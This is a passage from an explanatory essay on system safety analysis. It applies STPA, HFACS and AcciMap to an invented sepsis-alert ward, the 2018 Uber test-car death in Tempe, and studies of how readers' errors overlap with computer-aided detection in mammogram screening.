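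A loss scenario explains why an unsafe control action would occur, or why a correct command would not be carried out. The second kind is easy to overlook, as when a physician orders antibiotics promptly but an overstretched nurse hangs the drip two hours later. To explain an unsafe control action, the analyst considers whether the controller was not working, followed a poor decision rule, received a bad instruction from another controller, or had a wrong process model. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) notes that analysts can add a model of the human operator, which states their assumptions about what that person knows and intends.

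In the first row of the table, the physician does not order antibiotics because they believe that nobody on the ward has sepsis. They believe this because the nurse has not called. The nurse has not called because there is no alert, and the nurse takes this to mean that nobody has sepsis.

An investigator might stop there and record automation bias, but an STPA analyst also asks what feedback produced the nurse's belief. The ward's screen is blank whether a patient's score is low, just below the threshold, or unavailable because a laboratory result is missing. Leveson and Thomas warn about controllers who assume a default value when feedback does not arrive, and this nurse assumes by default that the patient is well. Experience supports this assumption, since 855 of the 865 patients without an alert do not have sepsis, and a nurse who trusts the blank screen is right almost 99% of the time.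 The monthly review leaves out the other ten, so nobody tells the nurse about them.

The analyst can now write a more useful constraint: no patient may go more than four hours without a bedside check for sepsis, whether or not the software has raised an alert. Nurses may skip a ward rule on busy nights, so the design needs to enforce the constraint. Instead of a blank, the screen could show "low score", "near threshold" or "no score", along with the time of the last bedside check. After four hours the entry would change to "check due" and stay that way until the nurse recorded the patient's pulse, breathing and alertness. If the check were half an hour overdue, the screen would notify the nurse in charge.

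This requires staff time, which a higher level of the control structure has to provide. If each check takes five minutes and two nurses share thirty patients, checking every patient once every four hours takes 150 of the nurses' combined 480 minutes, nearly a third. Managers who adopt the constraint without changing the roster have not enforced it. The change also creates new ways to fail. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) recommends repeating the analysis whenever designers add a controller such as an automated warning. Repeating it here might show that nurses enter normal values just to clear the screen, or that they miss reminders among the false alerts.

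Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They developed the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. Analysts using STPA deliberately consider the worst case and ignore how likely each scenario is. This stops them from dismissing a danger because a safeguard exists, but it gives a hospital with money for only one change no estimate of which scenario will harm the most patients.

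### Sensor or controller

The most important modelling choice for software that gives advice is whether to treat it as a source of feedback or as a controller. The table of controllers above leaves out the software because the analysis treats it only as a source of feedback to the nurse, like a thermometer. The analyst could instead have placed it above the nurse, as a controller that issues the command "assess this patient now".

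The handbook counts something as a controller if it makes purposeful decisions to achieve a goal, usually with some authority over whatever receives them. Triggering a response is not enough, so a high temperature reading that causes a controller to switch on a fan is still feedback. By this test, the same software could be a sensor in one hospital and a controller in another. A score that a nurse is free to ignore is feedback, but if the hospital requires staff to hold a sepsis huddle after every alert, the alert carries the hospital's authority and works as a command.

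In her 2004 paper, Leveson leans towards treating a decision aid as a controller. She argues that it controls the process indirectly and must contain a model of that process, and she rejects the common claim that such software is not critical to safety because a person makes the final decision. One of her examples is TCAS, which advises pilots how to avoid a collision. She describes the pilot as its main actuator, the part that carries out a command, though one "who may or may not respond". *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists agents built on large language models among the possible controllers, alongside people, teams and ordinary programs.

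An analyst who treats the sepsis software as a sensor asks whether its readings are missing, late, wrong or easy to misread, which is how the blank screen came to light. But sensors give no commands, so when the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, only people's actions count. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), which applies STPA to algorithms used by public bodies, gives an example. If a person has the power to overturn a tool's wrong recommendation and does not, perhaps because of automation bias, the analyst records an unsafe control action of the "not provided" type. The entry is correct, but an analyst who stopped there would have found only a human error.

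If the software is a controller, the analysis also lists its unsafe control actions, which are failing to raise an alert when a patient has sepsis and raising one when a patient does not. Listing the second brings the harm from false alerts into the analysis. Ashby's conditions also raise the questions of who chose the software's goal and how it gets feedback on the patients it did not flag, which do not arise for a thermometer. In this hospital, that feedback comes only through retraining, from records in which some untreated sepsis patients are labeled healthy.

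However, this choice can hide the nurse's judgement. It treats the software as giving commands and the nurse as carrying them out. When a nurse rightly ignores a false alert, the analysis therefore shows only a command that was not carried out. An engineer might then press nurses to comply, which would be the wrong remedy for 95 of the 135 alerts.

Leveson and Thomas reassure beginners that mislabelling a command as feedback rarely changes the results, because a missing command overlooked in the third step will be found as missing feedback in the fourth. This is true for the patient whose sepsis raised no alert. It is less convincing for false alerts, because the fourth step works back from a decision about one patient, and the false alerts that wore out the nurse were about other patients. An analyst might still find them by asking why the nurse had stopped looking at the screen, but would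 have to think of asking that.

A reasonable solution is to split the software's output into the score, which is feedback to the nurse, and the alert, which is a command that the nurse may refuse. The threshold is a command from the managers to the software. This makes the analysis longer, but it covers the false alerts and still treats the nurse as a decision-maker.

### Dobbe's lessons for AI

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology also treats an AI system as a controller that must meet Ashby's four conditions. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies seven lessons from Leveson's book to AI. The first is that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". The Mars lander shows why it is not sufficient. High reliability is not necessary because other parts of a system can catch an unreliable component's errors. Dobbe argues that engineers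 should expect AI models to fail and should examine the safeguards around them most closely.

In the invented hospital's worse scenario, 26 of the 50 sepsis patients receive treatment in time. If the vendor improves the model so that it catches 45 patients instead of 40, and the nurses behave as before, that number rises to 28. If the nurses are attentive, 43 patients receive timely treatment even with the original model.

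Dobbe gives the example of software that predicts crime. Engineers may adjust the model until its output meets some measure of fairness, but officers can still use their discretion to make more arrests in neighbourhoods that are already heavily policed. Those arrests then become training data for the next model. An analyst has to treat the police as part of the system to see this problem.

A later lesson extends the point to software in general. Leveson holds that fixing coding errors does little for safety, because nearly all serious accidents involving software come from flawed requirements. Dobbe sees large language models as an extreme case, because their flexibility makes it hard for developers to impose reasonable safety requirements on them. The lesson applies less well to a sepsis model, since misses within its promised error rate involve no coding error. Making the model more accurate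 would still help somewhat, as the two extra patients show.

Dobbe also wants engineers to think about constraints instead of chains of events and probabilities. Training a model to reduce its average error makes a dangerous output less likely but does not rule it out, so something outside the model has to keep the system safe. His example is a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing the highway. In its first statement, Tesla stressed that neither the driver nor the software had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky. The NTSB found that the software was not designed to identify crossing trucks, and that the car's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe concludes that if Tesla could not make the software detect such trucks, it should have restricted the software to situations where errors could not create a hazard.

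He says operators' errors are a product of the environment they work in, so designers should change that environment. He passes on three of Leveson's principles. Operators should have more than one way to reach a safe state, they should be able to act in small steps with time to see the effect, and they should be able to notice and reverse a mistake before it does harm. The "check due" entry on the ward screen applies the last principle by showing a forgotten check while there is still time to treat the patient.

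The remaining lessons concern organisations. Since systems drift towards higher risk, Dobbe recommends audits, incident investigations and reporting systems that people are not afraid to use. He repeats Leveson's view that blame is the enemy of safety, and recommends safety researcher Sidney Dekker's "just culture", in which an organisation decides in advance how it will judge mistakes and who will take part. Dobbe denies that this lets people escape responsibility. He cites Boeing as a warning, even though its industry was known for its safety culture. He writes that competition led the company to skip checks on how new engines would affect the 737 MAX's autopilot, and two of the aircraft crashed.

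Dobbe argues mostly from accidents others had investigated and does not carry out an STPA of an AI system himself. He concedes that applying these strategies to AI is not straightforward, because its flexibility makes good process models hard to write. He also warns that every such analysis reflects and reinforces someone's power. In the hospital, needless antibiotics count as a harm only because someone put L-2 on the list of losses, and a vendor whose customers worry only about missed sepsis might have left it out. Dobbe wants the people most exposed to harm to help design both the system and its safety controls.

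## The Uber test-car death in Tempe, analysed with both models

Unlike the invented hospital death in the earlier examples, the death of Elaine Herzberg is real, and researchers have analysed it with methods based on both models. On the night of 18 March 2018, Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo XC90 hit her at 39 mph. Experimental software built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving the car. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency, so she was the operator in this decision pipeline. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the federal investigation.

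### What the software detected

The car carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software combined their signals to detect objects, classify each as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", and predict its path. The prediction depended on the object's previous positions and on a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. "Other" objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

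The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, but then repeatedly changed how it classified her. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's previous positions and started again.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
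| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, but the software discarded the record of her sideways movement each time it changed her classification. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians sometimes crossing away from a crosswalk, although it trained its operators to look out for them. Operators told investigators that they encountered such pedestrians on the road. The NTSB doesn't explain why the classification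 kept changing, the gap Appicharla pointed out.

### Why the car did not brake

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency because avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Uber had programmed the software to hold off braking for one second in an emergency, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second the software would check the hazard, or the operator would take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the second began.

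After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. If hard braking could only reduce the force of the impact, it would instead sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

The one-second delay probably mattered less than the earlier errors. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the emergency began. If it had started braking at once, within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the brakes could not build up force quickly enough. With the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been about 23 mph. For more than four seconds before the emergency began, the software had detected her but predicted that she would stay out of the car's way. Uber later simulated the same scenario with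 revised software that kept an object's past positions when its class changed. In the simulation, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit her.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, City Safety, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with City Safety on, and the car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre reached a similar result on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on how to prioritise braking commands so that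 both systems could run together.

### The operator and her supervision

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, which operators used to note unusual events, but its data showed no such activity. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react to prevent the crash.

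Uber banned phone use at the wheel and had a camera facing each operator, but supervisors seldom watched the video unless someone had reported a violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video, and Uber gave her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

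Until the autumn of 2017, each car also had a second employee, who noted events on a laptop. Uber then introduced the tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it put more cars on the road. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations, who had no experience of safety management, also served as safety manager. Arizona did not require an application for tests with a person in the car, and the federal government only invited developers to submit safety assessments.

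The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, overseeing its operators poorly and lacking measures against their complacency. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

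The NTSB does not determine legal liability. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, Shepardson reported for Reuters. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* reports that the plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

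### HFACS and STAMP-CAST, level by level

Before the final report came out, *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019) applied eight methods to the crash. The RAC Foundation, a British motoring research body, had commissioned the work to choose a method for a trial of road-crash investigation. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues republished the comparison as a research paper under the same title.

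The eight methods included HFACS, the checklist of causes based on the Swiss cheese model, and STAMP-CAST, Stanton's name for Leveson's method of accident analysis. A third, AcciMap, is Rasmussen's diagram linking the decisions behind an accident across levels from equipment to government. Fault trees, Bow-Tie and STEP represent an accident as branching causes or a timeline, and FRAM and EAST-BL as a network of tasks or information.

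The next table arranges Stanton's HFACS and STAMP-CAST entries by level, with the HFACS category in brackets.

| Level | HFACS | STAMP-CAST |
|---|---|---|
| International bodies and carmakers | No entry | No standards for vehicle automation; Volvo let Uber disable City Safety |
| Federal and state government | No entry | No rules or risk assessment for testing automated vehicles |
| Industry associations and local government | Paving on the median looks like a crossing; warning sign unlit (physical environment) | No industry standards for road tests; paving on the median looks like a crossing |
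| Uber as a company | Test programme fails to identify risky behaviour (organisational process) | Training does not prevent phone use; nobody identifies the hazard of disabling City Safety |
| Local supervision | Too many tasks for one driver (inadequate supervision); plans overlook drivers' risky behaviour (failure to correct a problem) | Police do not stop a pedestrian who is under the influence of drugs |
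| Car | City Safety disabled; obstacle misclassified (technological environment) | City Safety disabled; obstacle misclassified; driver gets no warning |
| Operator | Conflicting tasks (physical or mental limitations); loses track of the road (perceptual error); allegedly watches a show (routine violation) | Does not brake |
| Pedestrian | Intoxicated (adverse physiological state); does not use the crossing (decision error) | Does not obey the sign |

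The two analyses share most of the facts close to the crash: the disabled braking system, the misclassification, the misleading paving, and an operator and a pedestrian who did not follow the rules. Both also hold Uber responsible for failing to foresee how its staff might behave. Only the STAMP-CAST analysis includes governments, standards bodies, Volvo's permission and the lack of a warning, while only the HFACS analysis offers an explanation of the operator's behaviour, including her workload.

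Some of these differences come from how Stanton applied the methods. HFACS has a category for the technological environment, where a missing warning would fit. A full CAST would also have covered the operator's beliefs and circumstances, not just that she did not brake. But government is missing from the HFACS column because of the method itself, since standard HFACS stops at the operator's own organisation. That limit matters less here than it would in the hospital, because Uber both wrote the software and employed the operator.

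A method with more levels can also produce weak entries, because an analyst who looks for a controller at every level will usually find someone who might have acted. The STAMP-CAST diagram includes the police because they did not detect and arrest Herzberg before she crossed the road, but the study gives no evidence that any officer had a chance to do so.

Stanton does not make separate recommendations for the two methods, but their entries suggest different remedies. The HFACS entries suggest a full risk assessment of the test programme and fewer tasks for each driver. The STAMP-CAST entries add testing standards, regulation, a warning for the driver and a firmer stance by Volvo.

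The AcciMap analysis identified 19 organisations, people and objects that could have influenced the crash, and linked 39 events, decisions and failures. It also explains why Uber was testing in Arizona. California had revoked the registrations of Uber's cars in a dispute over permits, and Arizona's governor, probably hoping for investment, encouraged the company to test there instead. The HFACS and STAMP-CAST analyses omit this competition between states, which helps explain why Arizona required so little of Uber. Stanton's 21 detailed recommendations come from the AcciMap analysis and include mandatory test permits, a second driver, working safety systems and a rule that phones stay in the glovebox.

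### The ratings

The researchers then rated all eight methods. These are the main results for the three most relevant ones.

| Criterion | HFACS | STAMP-CAST | AcciMap |
|---|---|---|---|
| System levels covered, out of six | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Principles of accident causation covered, out of seven | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Evidence of reliability | Medium | None recorded | Medium |
| Evidence of validity | Medium | None recorded | Medium |
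| Ease of use | High | Low | High |
| Time needed | Medium | High | Low |
| Training needed | Low | Medium | Low |
| Suitability for road crashes | Medium | High | High |
| Built-in classification of causes | Yes | Yes | No |

A method is reliable here if different analysts, or the same analyst on another occasion, reach the same results with it, and valid if it detects the real underlying causes. Only AcciMap and STAMP-CAST covered every level from equipment to government, and Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap because it also did well on the other criteria.

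These ratings are informed opinion, not measurements. The three raters, Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker, also co-wrote the paper, and they don't report how often they disagreed. The levels and the seven principles both come from Rasmussen, who also devised AcciMap, and they admit that its high score on the principles is "no surprise". They do not seem to have favoured their own work, though, since they rated EAST-BL, which Stanton helped develop, below AcciMap.

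The reliability ratings deserve particular caution because the same team carried out all eight analyses, so the study cannot show whether other analysts would fill in the tables the same way. The team says that most of the methods have little evidence of reliability or validity, and worries that AcciMap's results could vary between analysts because it lacks a classification scheme. They call for further studies of AcciMap's reliability and validity before investigators rely on it.

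None of the criteria tested whether the findings about the Tempe crash were correct, although they can be checked, at least in part, against the final NTSB report.

### What the final report changes

Stanton worked from the NTSB's short preliminary report and from news articles. He warned that details might change, as several later did, but thought any changes were unlikely to affect the comparison of methods.

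| Stanton's account | The NTSB's final report |
|---|---|
| The software called for emergency braking, but nothing happened because Uber had disabled City Safety | Uber's software had its own braking, which its design held back; City Safety was a separate system |
| Uber disabled City Safety to avoid an erratic ride | The two systems' radars and braking commands could conflict; worry about false alarms was the reason for the one-second delay |
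| The software identified the pedestrian at the third attempt | It never classified her as a pedestrian |
| The road had no lighting | Five of the six nearby street lights worked and lit her path well enough for a driver to see her |
| No industry standards existed for road tests | SAE International, an engineering standards body, had published test guidelines in 2015 that covered operator training and oversight |
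| The driver had no warning | An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact |
| The pedestrian did not obey a small, unlit sign | The two signs on her side of the median faced the road, and the city later made them double-sided |

Some of the original entries are still close to the truth. An alert 0.2 seconds before impact was useless, and the SAE guidelines set no performance criteria. But the entry about the sign is doubtful in both analyses, because Herzberg walked into the road from the median and may have seen only the back of the sign.

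The error about the braking is the most serious because it affects the remedy. Stanton recommended that developers leave a car's built-in safety systems on, and the NTSB agreed that switching off City Safety had removed a useful defence. But an engineer who relied on Stanton's account alone could have restored City Safety and left Uber's software discarding the positions of reclassified objects and holding back its own braking. Neither the HFACS nor the STAMP-CAST analysis mentions either of these design decisions.

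Better facts would also have changed the STAMP-CAST analysis's general conclusion that the failures were mainly "control rather than feedback". The final report describes several failures of feedback. The operator did not know that the software kept reclassifying an object ahead, or that it had suppressed its own braking. Supervisors had video of the operators but rarely watched it. Arizona had no process for learning how Uber supervised its drivers. With this information, an analyst could trace a loop in which managers relied on operators to watch the road but did not regularly check that they did.

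The HFACS analysis contained a clue to the same problem. Stanton classed the operator's alleged viewing as a routine violation, which should have led him to look for supervisors who tolerated it, but his table lists none. The NTSB's evidence on phone use and video checks would have belonged there, although it shows that supervisors seldom checked, not that they knowingly tolerated the habit.

So Stanton was probably right that new facts would not change which levels each method covers. But the quality of the evidence affected how useful both analyses were at least as much as the choice of method did.

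### Was the operator a working layer?

Uber counted on the operator as its main defence in an emergency. The NTSB describes the other safeguards as layers too, in language close to Reason's, and criticises Uber for removing or weakening them. Uber had turned off City Safety, limited the software's braking, and removed the second employee from the car. All three decisions depended on the assumption that an attentive person sat behind the wheel, which made each easier to justify. In Leveson's terms, two controllers shared a task and each relied on the other, as Uber's engineers left emergencies to the operator, who left the driving to the software.

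That assumption was poor, given what the job involved. Vasquez had to watch the road and the software, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake, and note unusual events on a tablet. Yet she seldom needed to intervene. She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and that they detect failures less well when failures are rare. Improving the software could therefore have weakened this layer.

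Stanton puts much of the emphasis on eight-hour shifts alone in the car. Such shifts could well encourage people to look for entertainment, but their length explains little about this night. Vasquez had been on public roads for only 39 minutes, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Uber also required a break after at most four and a half hours of driving. Monotony and lack of company are more plausible influences than the length of the shift.

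The lack of an early warning is harder to dismiss. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. She could evidently respond to a prompt even though she often looked at her phone during the trip. But a three-second response would have been too slow for an alert at the start of the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. It might also have been too slow for City Safety's warning, which came 2.5 seconds before impact in Volvo's simulation. A useful alert would have had to come earlier, while the software was still switching between classes. Alerts that early might produce many false alarms on a busy street, and operators could learn to ignore them, as the nurses did in the hospital example.

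Even so, Vasquez deliberately broke a rule she had learned in training when she watched the television show, and an attentive driver could probably have prevented the death. The NTSB nevertheless calls her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Alberdi and colleagues' objection to the word "complacency" applies here too. Nobody compared her behaviour with how she drove an ordinary car, so the evidence cannot show how much of the distraction the automation caused. The 18 other violations, however, suggest that the problem was not hers alone.

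The operator was therefore a layer of defence that worked some of the time. Vasquez was looking down for about a third of the trip, and Uber had cameras that could have revealed this but did not use them to check. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph, it put two people in each car and had the passenger watch the road as well as take notes. A new camera sounded a chime whenever the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.

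## Mammogram reading: is the human reader a separate layer from the software?

Researchers who study breast screening have had specialists read the same mammograms (breast X-rays) with and without software. Nobody made the equivalent comparison in Tempe, between Vasquez's attention and how she drove an ordinary car. The screening results help show whether a person and a program act as two separate layers of defence and, if they do not, how much protection is missing.

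### The arithmetic of independent layers

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues for judging the human and software layers together. The paper responds to a study that called AI models unsafe for laboratories because they identified fewer than 70% of hazards. Radpour objects that a hazard gets through only if the researcher and the software both miss it. If the person misses 20% of hazards and the software misses 40%, together they miss 0.20 × 0.40, or 8%. If a tired night worker misses half of all hazards and the software misses 30%, together they miss 15%. By this arithmetic, even a mediocre program adds valuable protection, and Radpour draws it as an extra slice in the Swiss-cheese model.

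Multiplying the two rates is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning the software is no more likely to miss the hazards a person misses than any others. Radpour acknowledges that the errors must be only weakly correlated and that people must act on the advice. But the paper also asserts that the errors of advisory software "remain largely uncorrelated with human attentional failures", a factual claim that needs evidence.

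The error from assuming independence can be large. Let h(x) be the chance that the human misses case x, and m(x) the chance that the software does. If they examine the case separately, the chance that both miss it is h(x) × m(x). The overall rate of joint misses is the average of this product over all cases, written E[hm]. The covariance of h and m is defined as E[hm] − E[h]E[m], so

joint miss rate = E[h]E[m] + Cov(h, m).

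The first term is Radpour's multiplication. The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for the human also tend to be hard for the software, and negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly.

Suppose that 80% of cases are easy and 20% are hard, and that human and software are equally good.

| Cases | Share | Human misses | Software misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
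| Hard | 20% | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| All | 100% | 16% | 16% | 7.4% |

If the human reader's and the software's errors were independent, the joint error rate would be 16% × 16%, or 2.6%. The true rate is 7.4%, nearly three times as high, and the covariance accounts for the 4.8-percentage-point difference. The errors overlap because the same cases are hard for both, not because either has influenced the other.

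A less accurate program might replace the software and miss 20% of both easy and hard cases. Its miss rate doesn't vary with difficulty, so the covariance is zero and the pair misses 16% × 20%, or 3.2%. A buyer who compared only accuracy would choose the first program, although pairing the reader with the second leaves fewer than half as many cases undetected.

### How far the misses overlap

In breast screening, a reader (a radiologist or another trained specialist) decides from the mammogram whether to recall a woman for further tests. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not recall. Early software, known as computer-aided detection, put marks called prompts on areas for the reader to examine. Its designers left the reader to judge whether a marked area was cancer.

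A British trial tested one such tool, R2 ImageChecker, with 50 readers. Each read 180 sets of mammograms twice, once with the tool's prompts and once without. Sixty of the women had cancer, and the tool failed to mark the cancer in 15 of them.

*Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) used the trial's data to study the overlap between human and machine errors. Without seeing the tool's output, readers made 2,994 decisions about women with cancer, and 741 of them (24.7%) were misses. If those misses had been independent of the tool's, the reader and the tool would both have missed the cancer in about 6.2% of the decisions. Both missed it in 14.3%. Readers missed 14% of the cancers that the tool could mark and 57% of those it could not.

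14.3% is also the lowest miss rate the readers could have achieved with the tool, if they had recalled every woman whose cancer it marked and kept all their other correct decisions. They actually missed 24.2% with the prompts, almost the same as without them. The overlap therefore explains why the possible gain was about 10 percentage points instead of 18, but not why the readers achieved almost none of it. Part of the reason is that readers sometimes dismissed a correct prompt as one of the tool's many false ones, so a cancer could get past both layers even when one had detected it.

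### Two models of a reader with a tool

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) had already set out two ways to model the reader and software as a pair. The "parallel detection" model assumes that the reader follows the tool's instructions, examining the films unaided before looking at the prompts. It treats finding a suspicious feature and judging it as separate steps. The pair misses a cancer if both fail to find the feature, or if at least one finds it and the reader then judges it harmless. The covariance formula applies to the finding step.

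They doubted that readers work this way. Finding and judging may not be separate steps in a reader's mind, and a reader may judge a feature differently because the tool has marked it. Their "sequential" model drops both assumptions. The reader sees the films and the prompts together, and the model needs only two miss rates for the reader, one for cancers that the tool marks and one for cancers that it fails to mark:

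P(reader misses) = P(tool marks) × P(reader misses, given that the tool marks) + P(tool fails) × P(reader misses, given that the tool fails).

The index t is the reader's miss rate when the tool is wrong minus the reader's miss rate when the tool is right. It is 0 if the reader does equally well in both cases, and 1 if the reader is right exactly when the tool is. Strigini and colleagues illustrate the model with invented figures, which they consider realistic in scale.

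| Cancers | Share in practice | Tool fails | Reader misses if tool marks | Reader misses if tool fails | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% | 0.04 |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% | 0.50 |

In this example, a reader using the tool misses 18.9% of cancers. If engineers cut the tool's failures on easy cancers to a tenth, the rate falls only to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. Difficult cancers are only a ninth as common as easy ones, but readers depend on the tool far more to find them. With a perfect tool, readers would still miss 16.6% of cancers, because they miss some that the tool marks.

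These predictions assume that readers' behavior stays the same, but Strigini and colleagues warn that readers may become less attentive as the tool improves. They also point out that a high t does not prove that the tool influences the reader. Some cancers in a class may be harder than the rest for both the reader and the tool, in which case the reader will do worse when the tool fails, even if the reader ignores it. To separate influence from shared difficulty, researchers have to compare readings of the same cancers with and without the tool.

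### Cancers that the software does not mark

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, compared reading with and without prompts almost by accident. The British trial contained too few tool failures for their model, so they assembled 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the tool had missed. Twenty readers from the trial read these cases with prompts. Their sensitivity was so low that the researchers suspected the cancers might just be unusually hard to see, so they asked 19 other readers with similar experience to read the same cases without prompts.

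| Cancers | Recalled with prompts | Recalled without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Tool marked the cancer (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Tool marked only other areas (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Tool marked nothing (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 | 52% | 68% |

The cancers were hard to detect, as the right-hand column shows, but readers with the tool did worse than readers without it. The gap was widest where the tool had marked nothing. Experienced readers later judged six of the cancers to be probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six, overall sensitivity was 61% with the tool and 73% without it.

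The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The tool also failed on a far higher proportion of cases than in normal use, and the researchers deliberately did not tell the readers. Few readers seem to have noticed. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the tool had missed the usual share of cancers, and five found its prompts more useful than before. The experiment measured what happens when readers learn to trust a tool on one set of patients and then use it on a set where it performs much worse. A clinic could face the same situation if its equipment or its patients changed.

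Readers who saw no prompts may have searched less carefully, or they may have noticed something doubtful and taken the lack of a prompt as a reason to dismiss it. Alberdi and colleagues watched readers at work and saw them do the second, but found no evidence of the first. This reasoning had some basis, because an earlier evaluation had found that the tool placed about two prompts on an average case, so a film with none was unusual and probably healthy. In the experiment, readers with the tool were also more often right about healthy women whose films had no prompts (94%, against 88% without the tool). The nurse who trusted the blank screen in the sepsis example made a similar inference.

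Software has improved greatly since then, but a newer experiment found a similar effect. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from England's screening programme, whose median experience was 14 years. The readers interpreted the cases unaided and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, gives the results for 60 cases. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool.

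Their gaze also changed slightly. On those cancers, the readers fixed their eyes on a point 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it, and each fixation was about 4% shorter with the AI. This is some evidence that they searched less carefully. But such a small change seems unlikely to explain a fall of 32 percentage points, so readers probably also relied on the lack of a prompt when they were unsure. All of them read without the AI first, and the order could have affected the result.

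False prompts did no such damage. On healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The researchers therefore advise vendors to focus on reducing missed cancers without adding prompts, because prompts slow readers down. This advice is sensible but may not remove the problem. If a tool misses fewer cancers, readers have more reason to trust an unmarked film and may be more likely to overlook the cancers the tool still misses.

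*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports an experiment in which radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. A change in gaze is therefore not necessarily harmful. The same habit saves effort when the software has marked the right place, but can lead the radiologist to miss a cancer when it has not.

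### Which readers does it harm?

The British trial had found no significant average effect of the prompts. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed its data to see whether opposite effects had cancelled out. They measured the difficulty of each cancer by the share of unaided readers who missed it. They measured each reader's skill, also without the tool, as the share of women with cancer the reader recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled. Then they estimated how the effect of the prompts varied with difficulty and skill.

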